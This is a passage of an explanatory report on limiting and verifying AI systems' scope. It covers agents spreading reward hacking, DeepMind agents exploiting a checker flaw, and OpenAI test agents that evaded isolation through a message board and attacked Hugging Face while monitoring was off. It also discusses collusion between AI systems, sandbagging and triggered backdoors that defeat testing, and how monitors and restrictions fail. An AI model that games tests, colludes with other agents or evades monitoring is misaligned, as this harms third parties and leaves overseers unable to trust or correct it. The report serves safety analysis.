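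By combining models, an adversary may be able to carry out a harmful task before any open-weight model can do all of it. The open-weight model only has to do the parts that a closed model refuses, and those may be the easy parts. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose as either model improved, so a restriction can become less effective even when the restricted model stays the same. A developer who wants to know how long its restrictions will work should therefore test its model together with the best open-weight models available, and repeat the test when a better one comes out.

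### Permissions that add up across agents

Permissions can combine much as skills do. An email assistant that can't make payments may be able to write to a shared folder that a payments agent reads. Someone who controls the assistant may then be able to get a payment made. If both agents need the folder for their jobs, a reviewer who checks each agent's permissions separately will find nothing wrong.

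In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes using an influence graph to review the agents together. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U could affect V and the consequences might reach far enough. U can affect V if it can write somewhere that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because an agent that delegates a task also reads what comes back. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do itself, plus everything that may be done by the agents it can reach along the arrows.

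To decide how far is far enough, Parisel arranges the company's files and services in a tree. The whole company is at depth 0, with divisions, departments and teams at depths 1, 2 and 3. The distance between actions a and b on two different resources is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F runs from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two. Each step up the tree multiplies the distance by four, so sensitivity can never outweigh a difference in level. In Parisel's example, F is 1.75 for the most important pairs:

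| Smallest unit containing both resources | Depth | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls team | 3 | 1.75 ÷ 128 | 0.014 |
| Finance department | 2 | 1.75 ÷ 32 | 0.055 |
| Operations division | 1 | 1.75 ÷ 8 | 0.219 |
| Whole company | 0 | 1.75 ÷ 2 | 0.875 |

Suppose one agent can write to an interest rate feed and a message queue. Both are in Finance, so its permissions span a distance of only 0.055. A second agent can read the queue and Engineering's software signing key. The first agent's influence on the second is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. Here that is the distance from the rate feed to the signing key, which is 0.219 because Finance and Engineering are both in Operations. Parisel sets the threshold for an arrow at exactly this value. Without any new permission, the first agent's reach now includes the signing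 key, and its span has quadrupled.

The method also searches for specific dangerous arrangements. In one, an agent that requests a release can write to the evidence file that the approving agent reads. Each agent is within Parisel's limit for a single agent, but together they could defeat the approval.

This analysis describes what might happen, and the paper applies it only to an invented company. An arrow doesn't mean that U can make V do anything in particular. The distance also ignores what the action is, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. In a company where every agent can message every other, the graph could contain too many arrows to help much in deciding which to remove.

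### Cheating that spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how easily agents influence one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

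Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record later cheated.

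Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted. In each network, one agent was set up to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

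An agent that sees another agent cheat on a test may take this as permission to cheat too. It can also copy the method from the agents' shared record, even if it would never have found it on its own. This is a problem for anyone who relies on agents lacking a skill, because a single agent that has the skill can pass it on.

The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

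In a Google DeepMind study, AI agents picked up a way to cheat from one another without anyone planting it. The company set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematics problems, with a library where they could see one another's successful solutions. One agent found a flaw in the checking system, and the trick spread through the library and later through messages. Within an hour and a half of the start, the agents had "solved" every remaining problem, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that other agents objected to the cheating without any prompting from people.

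A more serious case came from tests of hacking ability that OpenAI began in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but they could all reach an internal software repository, and some used it to set up a message board. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent assessment by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, describes a typical agent coming across the board and then joining the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

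Through the board, the agents encouraged each other and shared ways of breaking in. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, quotes one agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. But Anderson also points out that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the same agents might have behaved better in ordinary use.

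It is also unclear how much more agents can do together than separately with the same amount of work. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as independent ones for the same amount of text processed. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where agents can combine several flaws and act before the defenders respond.

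### Collusion between specialized systems

The Comprehensive AI Services model depends on many specialized systems checking and limiting one another. If they would all conspire against people, dividing the work among them would provide little safety. Drexler argued in 2019 that designers can avoid this, and restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Some systems would propose plans, others would look for faults in them, and people would choose. Drexler lists conditions that affect whether the systems could collude:

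| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that works if only some join | A plan that fails unless all join |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposing aims |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can't observe |
| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | No such shared knowledge |

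Drexler thinks designers have ordinary reasons to choose most of the conditions on the right. For example, several different critics find more mistakes than a single critic does, and any one of them can foil the others' deception by reporting it.

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about one another. If twenty systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, each may be able to work out that the others have reached the same conclusion, even if they can't communicate. People would then be relying on their ability to predict what much more intelligent systems will choose. Using systems to check each other for deception also requires them to understand deception, which a system that only designs proteins doesn't need to do.

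Drexler has to show only that some arrangement would prevent collusion, whereas refuting him requires ruling out every arrangement, and neither has been proved. Experiments on current agents can't settle what far more intelligent ones would do, but they are relevant to Drexler's conditions. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents slowed the cheating, and a team that included Claude Opus 5.5 would probably have had at least one member that reported the fault. This supports the idea that different systems are harder to draw into a conspiracy. Anderson similarly recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family.

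The OpenAI agents met most of the conditions on the left. Many were copies of the same model, they worked on similar tasks, and they found a way to communicate. Their large number was no protection, because an attack that needed only a few hundred participants could go ahead without the rest. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to each other. Developers therefore have to build Drexler's safeguards deliberately, because a large group of agents may not have them otherwise. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain about how agents will interact at scale.

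### Restrictions that survive combination

Sun and colleagues treat a harmful task as a list of pieces, which the adversary completes after obtaining every piece from somewhere. On this view, a restriction on one system prevents the harm only if it withholds a piece that no other system within the adversary's reach supplies. The restrictions from earlier sections differ widely by this standard:

| What the restriction withholds | Where else an adversary could get it |
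|---|---|
| An email assistant's ability to write persuasive letters | Almost any open-weight model |
| A closed model's hacking skill | An open-weight model, probably within a year |
| Viral proteins in a protein model's training data | Public databases and less than $100 of computing |
| Permission to send mail from the finance director's address | Only another system or person with that permission |

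Limiting a model's general skills works poorly because so many other models have those skills. Limiting rare skills can work well for a while, especially if the missing skill is the hard part of the task and the developer uses the time to fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit. The most durable restrictions are on access to things that can't be downloaded, such as a particular mailbox, a bank account or laboratory equipment.

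Even access restrictions fail if another system acts as a confused deputy for the restricted one. Removing an assistant's access to a payroll folder does little good if a reporting agent has access and answers the assistant's messages.

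## Whether a scope limit can be verified

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It may choose only from a short list of skin products. People could make three different claims about such a system: that it does its job safely, so that patients get suitable treatments; that it lacks some dangerous skill, such as knowing which painkillers sell well on the street; or that it can't take some dangerous action, such as prescribing those painkillers.

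Claims about an AI's skill at treating acne, its knowledge of painkillers and its ability to prescribe them need different evidence. A thousand well-treated patients would suggest that the AI is good at treating acne, but would not be evidence of what it knows about painkillers. The AI might know a great deal about painkillers and still be unable to prescribe any, if ordinary software blocks prescriptions for drugs that aren't on an approved list.

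### What a clean record shows

Suppose an AI fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

If an AI gets through n trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 100 trials with no failures suggest a rate below about 3%, because an AI that fails 3% of the time would get through all 100 only about 5% of the time.

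ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the three stages of Nolla's pilot. For the first 100 patients, two doctors have to approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which includes up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor checks a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a clinician. If the reviewers found no errors at all, the failure rate would probably be below 3% after 100 patients and below 0.6% after 500. (According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would make the total about 600 and the limit 0.5%.)

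Nolla needs only 95% agreement with the doctors to move to the next stage, along with no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Department of Commerce set a stricter standard for another company, Legion, whose AI handles prescription renewals. Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The table shows how high the true rate of disagreement could be, with 95% confidence, if each AI had a perfect record or only just passed.

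| Stage | Cases | Disagreements allowed | Limit with a perfect record | Limit with a bare pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first | 100 | 5 | 3% | 10% |
| Nolla, second | 500 | 25 | 0.6% | 7% |
| Legion, first | 250 | 4 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Legion, second | 1,000 | 9 | 0.3% | 1.6% |

Two good dermatologists might choose different creams for the same face, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Serious adverse events are a better measure of harm, and the 3/n rule applies to them directly because Nolla may not have any. But in the first stage the doctors can stop a bad prescription, so a clean record there is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. The first two stages can also be as short as four and eight weeks, which may not be long enough for some side effects to appear.

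How often doctors agree with an AI can also differ from how safe it is. In Utah's earlier pilot of prescription renewals, run by the company Doctronic, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That rate would be too low for Nolla to advance, yet the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months. Both findings come from a small pilot and rely largely on what Doctronic and its doctors reported.

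Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none failed, the failure rate would be below 0.03%, provided the cases resembled the patients who now use the app. The monthly sample is a much weaker check. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and one was dangerous, the sample would have a one in ten chance of including it.

The evidence also covers only the treatments that Nolla tested. Nolla is considering adding birth control, and a good record with acne creams would be little reason to trust the AI with that. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and to the services in Nolla's proposal, which the parties can change only in writing, so Nolla cannot add birth control without the state knowing. The agreement also forbids Nolla from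 disclaiming liability for physical harm that the AI's outputs cause.

### When an adversary picks the cases

The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the inputs the system will later receive, and an adversary can make that assumption false. Suppose an email assistant mishandles one message in a million. A company that tests it on 100,000 ordinary emails will probably see no failures, and will correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than 0.003% of such emails. But an attacker who finds a message that the assistant mishandles can send it every day, including to every other company that uses the same assistant, and the failure rate on those messages will be 100%.

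*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for this reason that testing alone can't give strong guarantees. It notes that users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed testing. Defences against prompt injection have failed in the same way. Utah's reviews have this weakness too, because reviewing 500 honest patients' cases reveals little about how the AI would treat someone who lied on the questionnaire to get a cream for a friend.

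Even without an adversary, conditions can change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an error, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below about three per million miles. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that as human drivers get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the old figure might then no longer apply.

### Waymo's freeway ban

A system can also perform well on average and still be weak in one part of its scope. Waymo says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. But on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

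The trouble was mainly with construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after several cars drove into closed sections, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported their return in July. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 on November 5, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that the episodes were largely isolated, but the department saw a pattern that earlier fixes had failed to correct.

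The department restricted only the part of the permit that covered freeways, so rides on ordinary streets continued. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states, but it can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the company has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can carry passengers on California freeways again.

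The overall crash rate can't prove that the cars handle construction zones safely, because it mostly reflects other kinds of driving. If the department wanted 95% confidence that the cars go wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 construction zones, the cars would have to get through about 3,000 zones without a mistake. Strictly speaking, Waymo would also have to restart the count whenever it changed the driving software. Checking that Waymo obeys the ban on freeway driving is far easier, because a car's location records show whether it has been on a freeway.

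### Showing that a skill is missing

A tester can show that a model has a skill by getting it to explain how to make a poison, for example, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. The tester may have used the wrong prompt, or may have had worse tools and less patience than a real adversary. The model might also hold back on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could recognize features that occur only in tests and behave differently when it sees them. Someone could also plant a behaviour during training that is extremely hard to find without knowing the phrase that triggers it.

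Testing more prompts doesn't prove that a scope limit holds. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts all fail to get past the limit, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind would work. But an adversary needs only one that works, and may look for it among prompts of a different kind.

Retraining gives better evidence. The tester fine-tunes the model on the hazardous subject and measures how quickly the skill appears. This gets past refusals and makes it harder, though perhaps not impossible, for knowledge to stay hidden. The result is most informative when the tester does the same to a similar model that was not trained on the subject. If the comparison model needs 300 million tokens to reach a certain exam score and the tested model needs only one million, the tested model probably had most of the knowledge already. If both need about the same amount,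 the knowledge was probably missing.

Attempts to restore unlearned knowledge have shown that unlearning mostly hides it, and they also give an estimate of how much effort an adversary would need to recover it. A successful attack sets an upper limit on that effort. An unsuccessful one shows only that this attack wasn't enough, and someone may find an easier method, as happened with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Anyone claiming that a model lacks a skill should therefore specify how much retraining the testers tried and whether they let the model search the web or read relevant papers.

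Occasionally the design of a system settles the matter without any tests, as it does for AlphaFold, which has no way to output text.

### The legal test of generality

European regulators have to decide which models are general-purpose because the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on their developers. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Regulators can't test every model on every task, so the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

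The rule allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training exceeded the threshold, and a model below the threshold can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

Developers can estimate the training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives

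6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²,

which is less than a quarter of the threshold. Those models would therefore normally fall outside the category, although they can answer questions on many subjects.

This test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure danger. A model that designs viral proteins doesn't generate language or pictures, so it normally wouldn't count as general-purpose, however hazardous it was. The test also applies to the model regardless of the job it does. An email assistant that runs on GPT-5.5 still runs on a general-purpose model, even if its operator has told it to discuss only invoices.

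### Rules that a computer can check completely

It is much easier to verify that a system can't take an action, provided that ordinary software decides which actions are available. Suppose an email assistant has ten tools, and the host software can show or hide each one. There are

2¹⁰ = 1,024

possible sets of visible tools, and a computer can check every one of them in well under a second. Compare this with the prompts the model might receive. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exactly 20 tokens long is

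100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

No computer could try them all, and most emails are longer than 20 tokens.

Suppose the company wants to ensure that the assistant never sends out payroll data. It could require the host never to show the tools for reading payroll files and sending mail at the same time, and to hide the mail tool once the assistant has read any payroll data. Without the second rule, the assistant could read a payroll file at one step and send its contents at the next. Of the 1,024 possible sets of tools, 256 contain both, and a reviewer can confirm that the host never shows any of these. The second rule requires the host to record whether the assistant has read payroll data. This doubles the number of situations to 2,048, which is still trivial to check.

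With 100 tools, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of visible tools, too many to list. A reviewer can still check the rule for each tool separately. If the code makes the sending tool visible only when "recipient confirmed" is true and "payroll read" is false, that restriction holds whichever of the other 99 tools are visible.

These checks don't depend on how capable the model is or what an attacker writes to it, as long as untrusted text can't set the facts that the rules rely on. They do depend on each tool doing only what it is described as doing. If a search tool could also run commands, the checks would be useless. They also cover only actions, so they can show that the assistant never emails a stranger but not that its emails to colleagues are accurate.

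### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about a system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

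How hard it is to verify a scope limit depends mostly on the specification. Verifying that Nolla's AI never prescribes an ingredient the patient has reported an allergy to needs no world model, because it involves only the questionnaire and the prescription. Verifying that the AI never worsens a patient's skin is far harder, because the world model has to predict what each cream does to different people. For AI that diagnoses diseases, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a model of the human body and of the environmental factors that contribute to illness.

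A proof is only as good as the world model behind it. Suppose someone proves that a system will stay safe for n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong at any one step is at most ε. The probability that the system really stays safe is then at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Long tasks therefore need much more accurate models than short ones.

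Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever they do. This avoids having to predict anyone's choices, but a range wide enough to include every adversary might leave few actions that the system could prove safe.

A possible objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every argument for safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an accurate model must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need to predict the world well. People might still be unable to understand such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding.

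The fraudster's letters are also hard to rule out with a specification, because the harm they do depends on context the model doesn't have access to. To forbid harmful letters, the specification would need a world model that included the recipient's accounts.

### From proposal to working systems

Engineers already use hand-built world models to check controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also list some simple devices that would be useful soon, such as a computer that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. The synthesizer would be a narrow system with a guarantee that would hold even if a very capable AI placed the order. The guarantee would cover only the pathogens in the synthesizer's specification, so somebody would have to keep the specification up to date.

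In 2024, even simple proofs about software took specialists a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of it, perhaps using a system trained only on mathematics and computer science. Such a system would know little about the outside world and so have less opportunity to seek power. General models have since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. The main difficulty now is probably deciding what to prove and building a world model that people have reason to trust.

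Some of the agent defences built since then apply part of the idea. CaMeL and Risk-Aware Causal Gating both have rules about tools and data, which serve as something like a specification, and ordinary software that checks every call against them. Neither has a model of the outside world, so they can't establish that a payment to an approved account is wise, although they can prevent an agent from paying an unapproved one.

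### Combining guarantees

Nobody is likely to prove much about a large system all at once. Engineers can instead divide it into parts, prove something about each part, and then combine the proofs. To do this, they need a contract for each part that sets out what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. An email assistant might have these three:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
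| Mail server | Nobody has stolen a colleague's login | Mail under a colleague's name comes from that colleague |
| Labelling software | Mail under a colleague's name comes from that colleague | Text from strangers has an "untrusted" label |
| Permission gate | Text from strangers has an "untrusted" label | No stranger's text can authorize a payment |

Each guarantee establishes what the next part assumes, so together they show that no stranger can authorize a payment by email. But if a thief steals a colleague's login, the labelling software treats the thief's mail as trusted and the gate accepts it, even though all three parts work as their designers proved they would.

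The agents that leaked job applicants' details failed because one of them relied on an assumption that another didn't guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues mention methods that divide a system into parts automatically and infer the contracts between them, which could help find such gaps.

Assumptions also affect how failure rates combine. Suppose a system has ten parts, all of which have to work, and each fails at most 0.1% of the time. The whole system then fails at most 1% of the time, even if the failures are related. With backups, the combined rate depends on whether the failures are independent. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks independently, an attack gets past both 0.01% of the time. If both filters run on the same model, they may miss exactly the same attacks, in which case the second adds nothing. Even filters that fail independently on ordinary attacks may not do so against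 an adversary, who will look for attacks that both miss.

Proofs about software can also fail because of the hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying chips. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore extend the contracts down to sensors, memory and processors, and build larger systems from hardware that reveals tampering.

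Since some assumptions will eventually fail, they also want systems to check them during use. A self-driving car would monitor whether the road still matched its world model. If it met something outside that model, it would switch to a backup system with fewer safety rules, such as stopping without hitting anyone. This would suit construction zones if the car could recognize them. This check is harder for the email assistant, because mail sent from a colleague's stolen login can look exactly like mail from the colleague.

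## Whether modular design makes behaviour easier to see

People who oversee an AI system need to see what it is doing in time to stop it. Many researchers hope that modular design will make this easier, but they use "modular" to describe two different designs. One is a system of separate services, such as a mail search and a summarizer, that send each other messages. The other is a single neural network whose modules are groups of artificial neurons that pass only numbers to each other.

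Messages between services can help people explain a system's behaviour from the outside, while modules inside a model might help them understand how the network produces it. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) calls the first kind of understanding explainability and the second interpretability; a system can have either without the other.

### Messages between services

Suppose a company divides its email assistant into three services. A customer asks how much they owe, and the assistant gives the wrong amount. The company's records show what each service received and produced:

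| Service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Customer's name | An invoice for $1,400 |
| Extraction | The invoice | "Amount due: $4,100" |
| Drafting | "Amount due: $4,100" | A reply asking for $4,100 |

Suppose a modular system for processing invoices gives a wrong reply because its extraction service swapped two digits. Developers can test that service alone on a thousand old invoices. If a single model had done the whole job, they would have only the invoice and the wrong reply to work from.

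Drexler argued in 2019 that modular design lets people understand and control a system even if every neural network in it remains opaque. A complex task has parts no matter what performs it, so a single system that does everything has to reproduce those parts internally, where nobody can see them. With separate services, an overseer can watch which ones a system uses, which Drexler called "a kind of 'mind reading'". A system that organizes food production would have good reason to call services for cooking and delivery. A call to a service for making nerve poisons should set off a warning, even if nobody understood how any of the services worked.

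Drexler also pointed out that a service can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. If none of the three services can open the payroll folder or receive anything from a service that can, the assistant can't leak a salary from that folder. The company can confirm this without reading their messages.

The food example works because each service has one speciality and a name that describes it. In many current systems, the cook and the chemist would be the same general model with different prompts. The list of calls would then show only that the system had called the same model again, and the overseer would have to read the request.

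Reading requests can reveal a lot. When the three agents described earlier leaked job applicants' details, researchers could trace the hidden instruction from the database agent to the main agent and then to the messaging agent. But someone has to be reading at the time. OpenAI's agents discussed their attack on Hugging Face in plain language on a message board while the company's monitoring was off.

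### What messages leave out

A message may also omit what influenced it. Suppose a purchasing service compares three suppliers and reports, "Choose the second supplier, which has the lowest price." The price may be correct, but the service might have chosen that supplier because of an instruction hidden in the supplier's catalogue, and the message would look the same. An overseer who has kept the service's inputs can remove the suspicious text and run the comparison again. If the recommendation changes, the text probably mattered. Such tests are easier when services are separate, but someone must first suspect the catalogue.

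Drexler expected that a system trained with access to an efficient outside tool wouldn't develop the same ability internally, so any use of the ability would show up as a call to the tool. This assumption is weak for today's general models. A model with a calculator can still do a sum without it, and the record of tool calls would not show the calculation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes it more useful for overseers to monitor the points where a model connects to other software. A model may be able to work out a plan without writing any of it down, but it can't send an email or open a file without a tool call that the host software can record or refuse.

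### Modules inside a model

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained networks to form internal modules on many simple tasks. They suggested that networks might be much easier to interpret if they could be broken into smaller parts.

The usual way to study a module is to switch it off and see what gets worse. In GRAM, for example, switching off the virology module mainly makes the model worse at virology. This is good evidence of what the module is for, but it doesn't show which facts the module contains or how the network uses them. Roland and colleagues measured only performance.

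The test can also mislead, because some parts of a network contribute to almost everything and switching them off damages every skill. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looked for circuits, the small sets of connected parts responsible for particular tasks in language models. Circuits made of large components were consistent, but circuits for different tasks shared most of their components. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but too inconsistent to describe how the model did the task in general.

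Modules can also depend on each other. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided layers of a small image-recognition network into groups of neurons. For each image, only the group that responded most strongly stayed on. The network learned on its own to use different groups for images of different things, such as dogs or vehicles. Related classes used the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's. When all the groups stayed on during training, they also specialized but came to rely on one another. Switching off one group in such a network could therefore disrupt skills handled mainly by another.

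An earlier method, which penalized connections between groups, produced neat clusters of connections with some loss of accuracy. Rossigneux and Haroun report that those clusters didn't develop meaningful roles, so being able to see modules in a diagram of a network doesn't necessarily make it clear what they do.

### Experts that can be labelled

Many large language models already contain modules, which developers added to reduce computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that neurons in toy versions were more likely to respond to a single concept, but left open whether this would be true of large models.

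Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. They tried to detect each concept from the activity of one or a few neurons. This worked better in the experts of mixture-of-experts models than in dense models, which use the whole network for every token. One mixture-of-experts model did better than a related dense model that used seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was greater in models that used a smaller share of their experts at once. The comparison probably favours experts somewhat, because the researchers picked the best of many experts for each concept.

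They then had one AI model write a one-sentence description of each of several hundred experts, based on 20 passages where that expert was most active. A second AI model used the description to pick out 10 new passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were. The study scored the results with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of chosen passages that were right and recall is the share of right passages that were chosen. Most experts scored above 0.8. This is less impressive than it sounds, since choosing all 20 passages would score 0.67, but some models' experts often scored above 0.9.

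Most of the experts handled narrower tasks than their name suggests. One closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, and another dealt with Iranian provinces and counties. An overseer looking for a single virology expert to monitor might instead find virology spread across dozens of experts. GRAM has an advantage here because its developers choose each module's subject before training. Herbst and colleagues also warn that a short label can hide important context, and that nobody should treat labels alone as a guarantee of safety.

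### Networks with few connections

Labelling an expert still doesn't explain how it works. The most detailed explanations so far come from networks with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights (the strengths of connections between parts of the network) to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Switching off almost everything outside a circuit did not harm performance on its task, but switching off the circuit severely harmed it.

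Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits and worked out the method each one used. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But in a text of 40 tokens, two give only 0.05, so the circuit may close only one bracket when a long nested list needs two. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on such lists, and it did. They could not have learned this just by switching the circuit off, which would only have shown that the model depended on it.

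Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights people could understand. They set one weight to zero, found the text where the model's predictions changed, and had an AI model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. One weight, for example, mattered mostly near words like "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. The rule passed only if the first step recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, the second recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

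| Model | Weights whose rule fitted the original text | Weights whose rule also held reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. The dense story model was small and had a very narrow subject, yet hardly any of its weights were understandable, which counts against the idea that narrowness alone makes a system easier to understand. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it may, but didn't measure it. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and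 a rule describes only the conditions under which a weight matters.

Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, according to Gao and colleagues, who think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have had some early success training a sparse model to imitate the internal workings of an existing dense one. For now, though, a company that wanted to use a sparse model to understand its email assistant would have to accept a far weaker assistant.

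### A purpose that no service can see

Dividing a task among services can also hide its purpose from each of them. Suppose an office assistant uses four services, each with its own log:

| Service | Entry in its log |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Found an hour on Friday when Dana and 14 colleagues are free |
| Room booking | Reserved the large meeting room for that hour |
| Purchasing | Ordered a cake for 15 people |
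| Messaging | Told Dana that Friday's budget review is in the large meeting room |

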